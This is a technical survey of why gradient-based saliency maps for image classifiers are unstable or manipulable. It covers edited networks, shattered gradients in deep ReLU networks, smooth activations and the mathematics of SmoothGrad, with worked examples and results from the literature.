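The theorems show that networks with misleading maps exist, and at least two groups have built some. Anders and colleagues trained a network to match the outputs of an existing image classifier while producing maps that resembled a picture of the number 42. On CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, the accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, and the new maps scored around 0.8 against the target on a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. The manipulation also worked on test images. A single manipulated network gave false maps under the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

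Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already edited large ImageNet networks by continuing their training with a penalty on the maps. Most of their edits targeted Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance scores backwards through the network, so they are only indirect evidence about input gradients. They trained ResNet50 to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame of every image. By their criterion this worked on 97.3 per cent of 10,000 validation images, while accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent. Their attempt to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images containing both worked for about 95 per cent of test images on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121, so some networks seem harder to edit than others.

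Heo and colleagues tested whether the edits had changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new maps could be right. They took a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered and disturbed parts of each image in order of importance, according to either the original map or the altered one. When they followed the original map, the edited network's output deteriorated almost exactly as the original network's did. When they followed the altered map, it deteriorated more slowly than with a random order. The edited network apparently still depended on the same regions, although its new map highlighted different ones.

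This differs from the case of f and g, where the maps disagree because the networks respond differently to x₂. Grad-CAM's derivatives are still correct on the edited network, but they no longer indicate what happens when large parts of the image change.

SmoothGrad maps were harder to alter without losing accuracy. On VGG19, producing a convincingly false one reduced top-five accuracy by about 10 per cent. This may be because, by the previous section's bound, two networks whose outputs also stay close on the noisy copies can't have averaged gradients that are far apart. An editor who only has to preserve outputs on clean images can change the averaged gradients more, but it may be hard to change a network's outputs on noisy images much without also changing its outputs on clean ones.

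### Removing the off-manifold part

If the problem comes from directions that lead off the data manifold, one remedy is to remove the gradient's components in those directions. Anders and colleagues estimated the realistic directions around an image by fitting a flat surface through its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few images for this method, so for that dataset they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

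After the projection, the original and edited networks had similar maps again, which suggests that the edit had mostly changed the off-manifold components. Networks trained specifically to falsify the projected maps were much less successful. The projected maps were also much less noisy, and the paper attributes the discarded noise to components that training leaves essentially random. I expect projection would make the maps look somewhat cleaner whether or not that explanation is right.

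The projection builds every map from directions in which realistic images differ, so each map will look more like an image regardless of what the network computes. The agreement between the two networks is therefore better evidence than how tidy the maps look.

In genomics, part of the off-manifold direction is known exactly. Networks usually represent each position in a DNA sequence by four numbers, one for each base (A, C, G and T). The base that is present gets a 1 and the others get 0, so the four numbers always sum to one. Adding any multiple of (A + C + G + T − 1) to a network's output therefore changes no prediction, but it adds the same constant to all four gradient entries at that position.

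The correction subtracts the average of the four entries from each of them. Suppose the gradient at some position is (5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.4). The average is 5.1, so the corrected gradient is (0, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The raw entries make the position look very important, but replacing A with T changes the output by only about 5.4 − 5.1 = 0.3, and the correction preserves every such difference. It needs almost no computation and no retraining, but it removes only the component along one of four directions. Real sequences never contain a mixture of A and T at one position, so training does not constrain the network's behaviour between the two, and the gradient can still be a poor estimate of the effect of a full substitution.

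### Networks that differ only by chance

Retraining experiments by Woerl and colleagues showed that ordinary training also produces networks with different maps. Across three architectures and two datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio of the input gradients was between 0.44 and 0.59. They found no correlation between this ratio and the quality of the predictions, so a well-classified image doesn't necessarily have a reproducible map.

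More elaborate methods helped only somewhat. Integrated gradients reached ratios of 0.58 to 0.74, and adding SmoothGrad to them gave 0.47 to 0.88. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, reaching at most 3.17 when applied near the top of the network. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, extra width reduced the noise, extra depth increased it, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling increased it greatly.

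These measurements used logit gradients, so some of the variation could come from a component that all the logits share. That component has no effect on predictions, and the experiments don't show how much of the variation it accounts for.

Other attribution methods and other types of model show the same variation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets using SHAP, which scores features by their average contribution to a prediction. Among pairs of models that made the same predictions, 35.4 per cent ranked the features substantially differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. The rankings were mostly similar within a type of model and differed most between types, such as decision trees and linear models.

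Training many networks and averaging their maps reduces the variation between training runs. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of networks, so Woerl and colleagues estimate that 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, that would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2. In the line example, averaging many linear networks would bring the weight on x₂ close to zero if the random starting weights are centred on zero.

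Averaging the gradients does not remove the effects of what the networks share, such as the architecture, the training settings and any bias in the training data. The average is also the exact gradient of the networks' average logit, so the resulting map faithfully describes the ensemble rather than any single network. That suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but a bank that uses only one of the 30 networks still needs that network's own map.

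### Networks trained on different data

In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia divided each of three image datasets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate parts, trained a network on each part, and compared the networks on test images. As the parts got smaller, the agreement between the networks' gradient-based maps fell faster than the agreement between their predictions. This fits the idea that it takes more data to stabilize a gradient than a prediction.

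The detailed figures are harder to interpret because they don't directly compare two networks' maps of the same image. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the reported rank correlation between maps fell from 0.37 with half the data to 0.28 with a sixteenth. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 0.12 to 0.03. To get these correlations, Choi and Farnia used one network to construct a disturbance of the image, then measured how much the disturbance changed the other network's map. They reasoned that it would have little effect if the two networks had similar gradients. One could equally expect a large effect, since an attack designed for one network should work better on a similar one.

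They also found that pairs of networks agreed almost perfectly on Grad-CAM maps when both had been pretrained on ImageNet. They argue that the additional data explains this, and it may, but starting from pretrained weights could also make two networks agree.

The theoretical argument compares two upper bounds on the gap between training and test performance, one for predictions and one for gradient maps. The bound for maps has an extra factor that grows with the size of each layer's weights. But a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger gap, and this one assumes activation functions without kinks, which excludes ReLUs. The theory also measures error against the gradient map of the network with the best possible test performance. In the line example, f and g could both be that network, so there would be no single correct map.

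### Whether the disagreement matters

In the essay *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas argues that the underlying mistake is to train networks on their outputs and then interpret something else. Two networks can agree at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients, so in Srinivas's view it is no surprise that researchers find gradients easy to manipulate and unfaithful. Srinivas would constrain the network to be as smooth as possible during training, which leaves the gradient less room to vary. Srinivas also writes that the gradients of standard networks "do not carry much structure naturally", a noticeable shift from the paper with Fleuret, where the goal was to explain why those gradients are so structured.

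A reader commenting on the essay agrees with the case for smoothness but explains the problem differently. The reader emphasizes that the networks' outputs match on nearly all the inputs we care about. Gradients partly measure behaviour on other inputs, such as images altered in arbitrary directions off the data manifold, so someone can change the gradients without anyone noticing.

This objection is convincing for the bank. No applicant has an income without the matching taxes, and once we remove that direction from the gradient, the discrimination is visible again. The objection is less convincing when unusual inputs can occur. If x₂ is a sensor that has always read zero, g will fail badly when the sensor drifts, and we can see this risk in its gradient but not in its test accuracy. An attacker can also deliberately choose inputs off the manifold.

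The objection also doesn't cover the logit shift, where the networks agree on every input and the mistake is to read one logit by itself. For differences between training runs, the strength of the objection depends on how much of the variation points off the manifold. Neither Woerl and colleagues nor Choi and Farnia separated that part from the variation along the manifold, but projecting the gradients onto the manifold's tangent space before comparing them could do so.

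## How depth and ReLU units make gradients fluctuate

Training leaves part of the gradient to chance, but this alone doesn't make the gradient differ between two nearly identical images. The network g in the line example had the gradient (1, 100) at every point. Similarly, a linear network with random weights would give the same saliency map for every image, even though the map would look like static. The map can change between two such images only if some units respond differently to them. In a ReLU network, these are the units that switch on or off between the two images, and depth can multiply their effect.

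### From a random walk to white noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this effect in an untrained network that takes one number x and returns one number. The network has random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced values of x between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

With one hidden layer, each unit switches on when x passes the unit's threshold and then adds its output weight to the slope. The slope at x is therefore the sum of the output weights of all units with thresholds below x. As x increases, the sum changes by one small random weight at a time, so the slope follows a random walk. Nearby values of x have similar slopes because their sums share nearly all their terms.

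With 24 layers, the slope looked like white noise. Its value at one grid point was almost useless for predicting its value at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. The slope of a 50-layer residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, kept much more structure.

### Counting the paths that two inputs share

In a deep network, a change in the input reaches the output along many paths. Each path runs through one unit per layer, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. A path is active for an input if all its units are on, since any unit that is off blocks the change. The gradient is the sum of the weights of all active paths.

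Take two inputs and suppose that in each layer of N units, half are on for the first input, half are on for the second, and a quarter are on for both, as if fair coin flips had decided. Over L layers, each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, but only (N/4)^L paths are active for both. The share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other is

(N/4)^L / (N/2)^L = 1/2^L.

This share equals the correlation between the two gradients over random draws of the weights. The weights are independent and average zero, so the products along two different paths are uncorrelated, even when the paths share some connections. Only paths that appear in both sums contribute to the covariance. Weights are usually initialized with variance 2/N, which gives the product along each path a variance of (2/N)^L. Each gradient then has variance (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1, and their covariance is (N/4)^L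 · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

A residual network adds a skip connection around each layer, which is active for every input. Without normalization, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. This still falls exponentially with depth, but more slowly than in a network without skip connections.

Batch normalization rescales the values entering each unit to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. This holds each new layer's contribution to a fixed size while the signal on the skip route keeps growing, so later layers change the total relatively little. Designers can also multiply each contribution by a constant β, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L) in very deep networks. This formula describes the rate of decline and can be far off in shallower networks (for β = 0.1 and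 L = 10 it exceeds 1), so the normalized rows below use the exact products from the proof.

| Network | L = 10 | L = 24 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 0.00000006 | practically 0 |
| Residual, no normalization | 0.056 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Residual, normalized, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Residual, normalized, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.7 |

### What the theorems cover

The theorems apply to fully connected networks with random starting weights. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, gradients for different images became unrelated much faster in plain networks than in residual ones.

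"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) tries to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. Training averages gradients over a batch of examples, and if those gradients are unrelated, or "shattered", they largely cancel. To test this, the paper introduces starting weights that make a network exactly linear at first, so that its gradients cannot shatter. With these weights, networks of up to 198 layers without skip connections trained about as well as residual networks, whereas plain networks of that depth with ordinary starting weights did worse than a linear model.

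For saliency maps, the theorems' most important limitation is their assumption that only a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs. Such inputs are effectively unrelated, but an image and an imperceptibly altered copy have far more active units in common. If a fraction s of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other in every layer, the same counting gives a correlation of s^L after L layers. With s = 0.98, this is 0.62 after 24 layers and 0.13 after 100. Depth can therefore magnify a small disagreement, but the theorems don't establish how large s is for nearby images.

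The assumption also depends on batch normalization. In untrained plain networks without it, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the proportion of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth. By layer 50, each unit was either on for all inputs or off for all inputs. Such a network is close to linear on those inputs, so its gradients should be much more alike than one would expect from 1/2^L.

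### Does shattering survive training?

Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, but Sarpong and Commey list it as a known property of deep networks and say it increases with depth. The evidence from trained networks is mostly indirect.

One way to measure how much gradients fluctuate is to count the borders between linear regions. A deep network can have exponentially many. With suitable weights, 3n + 4 units can produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick showed that small random changes to the weights remove most of the teeth (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019). They also proved that in randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. When they trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the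 number of regions along a line dipped early and then recovered, staying close to the number of units throughout.

The distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. If the same rule holds for a network with a million units, almost any change to an image will cross some border. These distances don't show how much the gradient changes at each crossing.

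Borders also become sparser near the data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, followed closed loops through the input space of a trained MNIST network and counted how often units switched. Units switched less often and the class probabilities had smaller gradients near training examples than elsewhere. The switching counts are stronger evidence than the gradients, because high confidence shrinks the gradients of a network's probabilities but doesn't affect the counts.

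Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, discuss a further drop in the number of borders near the data, which they observed in their own experiments. The drop comes late in training, often when the training loss is already close to zero, and coincides with better resistance to adversarial examples. Hanin and Rolnick trained for twenty epochs, which may have been too few to see it. Patel and Montúfar also prove that a low density of borders limits how much the output can vary over the data.

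A more direct measure is the angle between the gradients at an image and at a noisy copy. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the cosine of this angle for the loss gradient, with random noise of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Before training, an 18-layer residual network had an average cosine of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, so its gradients at nearby inputs were not shattered.

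However, training can make the gradients fluctuate sharply. The paper studied a form of adversarial training that saves compute by constructing each attack in a single step. The cosine was 0.95 until around the 23rd epoch, then fell to 0.05 within one epoch. The network had learned to defeat the single-step attack without becoming robust, and its accuracy against a stronger attack fell from 40.1 per cent to zero.

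The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image most of its units were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Gradients can therefore shatter without depth, although this collapse comes from a particular training method and may be rare in ordinary networks.

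Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much random noise changes whole maps for ordinary trained networks. They randomly added or subtracted 8 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs. On average, the maps before and after shared fewer than 30 per cent of their 1,000 most important pixels. If an image has about 50,000 pixels, two random selections of 1,000 would share around 2 per cent, so the maps were unstable but far from unrelated. Their overall shape also changed little.

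Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With noise of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, accuracy fell only mildly, while the correlation between maps fell much faster.

So gradients can still differ sharply between nearby inputs after training, but these experiments don't connect that instability to depth. The best evidence on the effect of depth comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose theorem linking sharp changes in a network to speckle we covered under ill-posed problems. When they varied the depth of their trained networks, the amount of fine detail in the gradient maps barely changed.

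Mehrpanah and colleagues' other comparisons fit the theory of shattering only partly. Batch normalization made the maps considerably more detailed, which is plausible because it makes units switch more often between inputs. Skip connections also added a little fine detail, although in the theory they keep gradients more alike across inputs. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured detail within one map. These measures can differ widely, as in the random linear network, where gradients are perfectly correlated across inputs but each map is pure static.

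### Replacing the ReLU with a smoother unit

Smilkov and colleagues suggested that ReLUs partly caused the noise in the gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by changing only the network's activation function.

They needed a number for how speckled a map is. In terms of waves across the image's width and height, fine speckle has a high frequency. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

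EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω,

or the average frequency weighted by power. A map with half its power at 2 waves per image width and half at 100 has an expected frequency of 51. Before computing it, they replaced each gradient value with its rank within the map, so that a few extreme pixels could not dominate.

Their theorem explains how a kink in the network could produce speckle across the image. It approximates a trained network's output as a weighted sum of similarities between the input and each training image. For ReLU networks, the similarity behaves roughly like e^(−|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two. The slope of this function jumps from 1 to −1 as Δ passes through zero, whereas the slope of a smoother similarity such as e^(−Δ²) changes continuously.

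Along a row of pixels, Δ changes sign wherever the image goes from brighter than a training image to darker, or the reverse. With the kinked similarity, the gradient jumps between neighbouring pixels at these points, and sharp jumps contain a lot of high-frequency power. This argument requires neighbouring pixels in each image to have similar values, because otherwise the images themselves would add sharp changes.

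The proof is greatly simplified. It uses a single training image and applies the similarity function separately at each position, while a real network responds to whole images. The proof seems more useful for suggesting a possible mechanism than for guaranteeing how any particular network behaves, so most of the evidence comes from the experiment.

For the experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a version smoothed by a Gaussian. In practice they used a close approximation called softplus,

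softplus(t) = (1/b) · ln(1 + e^(bt)).

The unit's slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around t = 0. The rise is more sudden for larger b, and the unit becomes an ordinary ReLU as b goes to infinity.

They trained small convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalization, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two resolutions. They used ten random seeds for each of these four datasets and averaged the spectra of the maps over 1,000 images. In all four, the expected frequency rose on average as the units became sharper, although it varied noticeably between seeds.

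This is good evidence that the kink causes part of the speckle, but the networks were not very accurate. ReLU networks learned faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues compared networks at a similar stage by stopping training at a validation accuracy of 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, 70 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on Imagenette. The ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette reached more than 87 per cent. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, sharper units still tended to give more detailed maps, but the trend was less clear, and the smoothest networks were less accurate.

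The result may not carry over to other architectures. In vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, ReLU gave an expected frequency of 0.239, slightly lower than the 0.248 for GELU, a smooth alternative. The theory predicts the opposite order. The group suggests that transformers correspond to a different similarity function.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap between a network and its smoothed stand-in as the squared difference between their gradients, summed over the data. The gap is zero for a plain gradient map because it uses no stand-in.

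Many methods never construct their stand-in explicitly, so the group estimates the gap by how much the expected frequency changes when a method replaces the plain gradient. The estimates for the small Imagenette networks follow, in units that are meaningful only for comparison.

| Map | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network (b = 0.9): expected frequency | Smooth network: gap |
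|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad reduced the ReLU network's expected frequency by about 27 per cent, while the smooth units reduced it by 48 per cent with no gap. SmoothGrad made much less difference on larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, lowering expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for a ResNet50 and from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer.

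The zero in the smooth network's column does not apply to a ReLU network already in use, so anyone explaining that network still has to choose between the speckled map and a gap.

The estimate also misses some differences between maps. Shifting a map sideways doesn't change its expected frequency, which the paper counts as an advantage, but the shifted map would highlight the wrong pixels. A small estimated gap is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, although a large one does show that the method has changed the level of detail.

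### Curvature

How fast the gradient turns as the input moves depends on the function's curvature. For a smooth function and a small change δ in the input,

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the gradient never changes. In a ReLU network H is zero inside each linear region, so all the change happens at the borders, where the second derivative is infinite.

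In the two-pixel network, brightening one pixel by 0.01 changed the gradient from (1, 2) to (6, −3), which is perpendicular to the first. If we replace both ReLUs with softplus units (b = 10), the gradients at the same two images become about (3.25, −0.25) and (3.87, −0.87), only 8 degrees apart. The predicted class is still A at both images. Both smoothed gradients lie between the original ones because the softened unit is partly on at both images.

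Curvature matters more when there are many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a smooth curve. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and w has length 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so the same invisible change per pixel shifts w·x seven times as much for the larger image. Consistent with this, they found maps on CIFAR-10 harder to alter than maps on ImageNet.

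In this simple model, every gradient entry changes by the same proportion, so a map of relative importance would look the same. Changing the pattern of the map requires several units whose weight vectors point in different directions, and a real network has many of these.

### Editing an image to change its map

To show that saliency maps are fragile, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted an ordinary adversarial attack to follow the gradient of the change in the map while keeping the predicted class the same. Computing this gradient requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replaced the ReLUs with softplus units during the search and then tested the edited images on the original network.

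Some attacks reduced the scores of the most important pixels, and others moved the map's centre of mass. Both kinds of attack changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size. In one example, changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels moved the highlights from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the photo as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack.

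Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. If h(x) is the map, h* the target map and g(x) the network's output, their search looks for an edited image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the output the same. The experiments used VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, and 100 random images for each of six attribution methods. Hardly visible edits could give an image of a dog the map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

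All the images with a given output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. To change the map without changing the output, the attacker moves the image along the surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. If the surface is a circle of radius 0.01, moving 0.016 along it turns the gradient by about 90 degrees. On a circle of radius 1, the same move turns it by less than one degree.

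For networks with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalized gradient is at most

b · C · (distance moved along the surface),

where C depends on the weights. A smaller b lowers this limit. For a ReLU network, b is infinite and this bound says nothing, although their 2020 paper derives a bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights.

This suggests a defence that needs no retraining. They kept the trained weights but replaced the ReLUs with softplus units when computing the map, and lowered b. The maps of manipulated images then resembled the original maps again, and b around 1 worked well. They prove that, for a single unit, this substitution is equivalent to averaging the ReLU's gradient over random noise, so it is closely related to SmoothGrad. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed map directly, but these attacks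 were substantially less successful.

These results make it unwise to assume that an image's gradient map describes every image that looks like it. But Ghorbani and colleagues emphasize that the edited image's map is also correct, and that the maps differ because the network itself is so sensitive.

### Which part of the noise belongs to the function

Kim and colleagues list "the maps are truthful" and "the gradient is discontinuous" as separate hypotheses about noisy maps. They can both be true, because even a discontinuous gradient describes how the function behaves at each input.

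Only some of the speckle is shared by the gradients at nearby inputs. If the gradients at random points around an image have similar lengths and an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their mean is about c times that of a single gradient. The cosine of 0.85 for the untrained residual network therefore suggests that very roughly 85 per cent of the squared length was common to the neighbourhood, and the rest changed from point to point. After the collapse in fast adversarial training, almost none of the squared length was common to the neighbourhood.

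The common part can also be speckled, as in the random linear network. Making a map clean and making it stable are therefore different goals, though smoother units can help with both.

It is less clear how much of the fluctuation the network needs for its predictions. On Imagenette, smooth networks had about half the expected frequency of ReLU networks when both had reached 60 per cent accuracy, which means that much of the fine detail was unnecessary for that accuracy. This gives some support to Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture about the noise. However, the smoothest networks were less accurate after full training. Some of the sharp changes may help with difficult images, or smooth units may be harder to train because the standard starting weights were designed for ReLUs.

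## Averaging gradients after training

Smoother units give cleaner maps, but swapping them into a ReLU network already in use means explaining a slightly different network. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients without changing the network. This average has an exact mathematical meaning, so we can work out its benefits and drawbacks.

### The algorithm and its first settings

SmoothGrad needs an image x, a noise level σ and a number of copies n.

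1. For each copy, draw a separate random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Add these numbers to x to make a noisy copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class score at each noisy copy.
4. Average the n gradients, entry by entry.

If z₁, …, zₙ are the arrays of noise, the result is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(x + zᵢ).

Smilkov and colleagues tested this mainly on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They settled on a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, which balanced the sharpness of the map against preserving the structure of the original image. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 25 to 51 brightness levels, so the copies are visibly grainy. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

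The SmoothGrad paper evaluates its maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's highlights fell on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was largest when the object stood against a uniform background, but the researchers could not explain why. They also capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few huge entries can leave the rest of a map almost black. Display choices like this one partly determine how clean a published map looks.

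### What the average estimates

Let z be random noise of the same kind, and define the smoothed function as f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)], where E is the average over all possible noise. Then

∇f_σ(x) = ∇E[f(x + z)] = E[∇f(x + z)].

The first step applies the definition of f_σ, and the second swaps the derivative and the average. The swap is valid for a ReLU network because its slopes are bounded and the noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so it estimates the gradient of f_σ. Replacing f with f_σ is mollification with a Gaussian kernel, and σ is the regularization parameter.

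For the two-pixel network, we can compute the average exactly. The unit h₁ is on for almost all noisy copies. If h₂ is on for a fraction q of them, the smoothed gradient is (1, 2) + q·(5, −5).

| σ | Gradient at (0.60, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.61, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (6, −3) |
| 0.001 | (1.01, 1.99) | (6.00, −3.00) |
| 0.01 | (2.94, 0.06) | (4.32, −1.32) |
| 0.1 | (3.44, −0.44) | (3.58, −0.58) |

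At σ = 0.1 the two images have nearly the same map. But the entry for x₂ is now small, although x₂ matters on both sides of the border. Raising x₂ increases the score at a rate of 2 on one side and reduces it at a rate of 3 on the other, so the two rates mostly cancel in the average. To prevent this, some variants square the gradients before averaging. At the first image, squaring gives about 18.1 for x₁ and 6.4 for x₂, but it discards the signs, and the result no longer estimates the gradient of f_σ.

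### Sampling error and bias

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a finite number n of noisy copies, so its result differs by chance from the exact smoothed gradient, ∇f_σ. If an entry has standard deviation s across the copies, the chance error in its average is about s/√n. In the two-pixel network at σ = 0.1, the entry for x₁ is 1 or 6 about equally often, so s is 2.5 and 50 copies leave an error of about 0.35. The exact maps of the two images differ in that entry by only 0.14. With 50 copies, the estimated maps can therefore look more different than the exact ones, unless both images get the same noise. With 5,000 copies, the error falls to 0.035.

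Using more copies does not change the bias, which is the difference between ∇f_σ and ∇f. At the first image the plain gradient is (1, 2), and the average does not converge to this value as the number of copies grows.

It is hard to tell whether speckle that survives the averaging is chance error or part of the gradient of f_σ itself. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, show a SmoothGrad map of a dog that seems to settle after 50 to 70 copies, but at 100 copies still has stray points around the dog's outline and little detail in its face. They conclude that SmoothGrad has reached its limit. However, going from 50 to 100 copies reduces the chance error by only 29 per cent, which is easy to miss by eye. The speckle could also come from f_σ. For example, a linear network with random weights has a map of pure static,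 and SmoothGrad returns that map unchanged.

### A series and a straight-line fit

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, described the bias with a Taylor series. In one dimension,

f′(x + z) = f′(x) + z·f″(x) + (z²/2)·f‴(x) + …

Averaging removes the odd powers of z, because positive and negative values cancel, and the average of z² is σ². This leaves

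f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

A quadratic function therefore has no bias, however strongly it curves. For other smooth functions and small σ, the bias grows with σ².

From this series Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth", since the result is just the plain gradient plus terms in higher derivatives. That conclusion seems mistaken, because those terms are the smoothing. For sin(kx), the series adds up to

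k·cos(kx)·(1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …),

and the bracket is the expansion of e^(−k²σ²/2), the same factor that flattened the rippled line.

The series also describes ReLU networks poorly. Inside a linear region all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series predicts no change, whereas averaging moved (1, 2) to (3.44, −0.44). Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but argue that networks can approximate smooth functions. This doesn't resolve the problem, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives.

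*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with a version of LIME, a method that alters the input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. This version adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model. With enough noisy copies, the fitted weights are exactly SmoothGrad's entries.

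To see why, write f_σ as an average of f weighted by a Gaussian density centred on x, and differentiate the density instead of f. This gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[z·f(x + z)] / σ².

Each entry is the covariance between one pixel's noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. For independent pixels, this is a least-squares slope, so the 3.44 in the table is the slope of the best linear fit to the logit over the noisy copies.

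The fit needs only the network's outputs, so someone without access to the weights can use it. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the least-squares fit needs at least 150,529 copies for a unique solution. SmoothGrad gets a whole gradient from each copy, and the number of copies in Agarwal and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of input values. In their experiments, which included data from online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than the linear fit.

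They also prove that the exact average changes little between nearby inputs. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input a distance r changes the averaged map by at most a fixed multiple of G·r/σ, regardless of the number of pixels. They give the multiple as 1/2, but the function f(x) = |x| shows that it has to be about 0.8. Averaging a finite number of samples adds sampling error.

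### More stability, less fidelity

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) examines a separate kind of stability, which is how much a map changes when the training data change. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the change between networks trained on two datasets that differ in one example. The bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the plain gradient times a factor that falls as σ rises.

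The reason is that, as shown earlier, two networks whose outputs differ by at most d have smoothed gradients that differ by at most about 0.8·d/σ. The theorem compares two upper bounds and not the actual changes, so it is weaker than it may look. For very small σ the factor is also greater than 1, so the theorem shows no benefit there.

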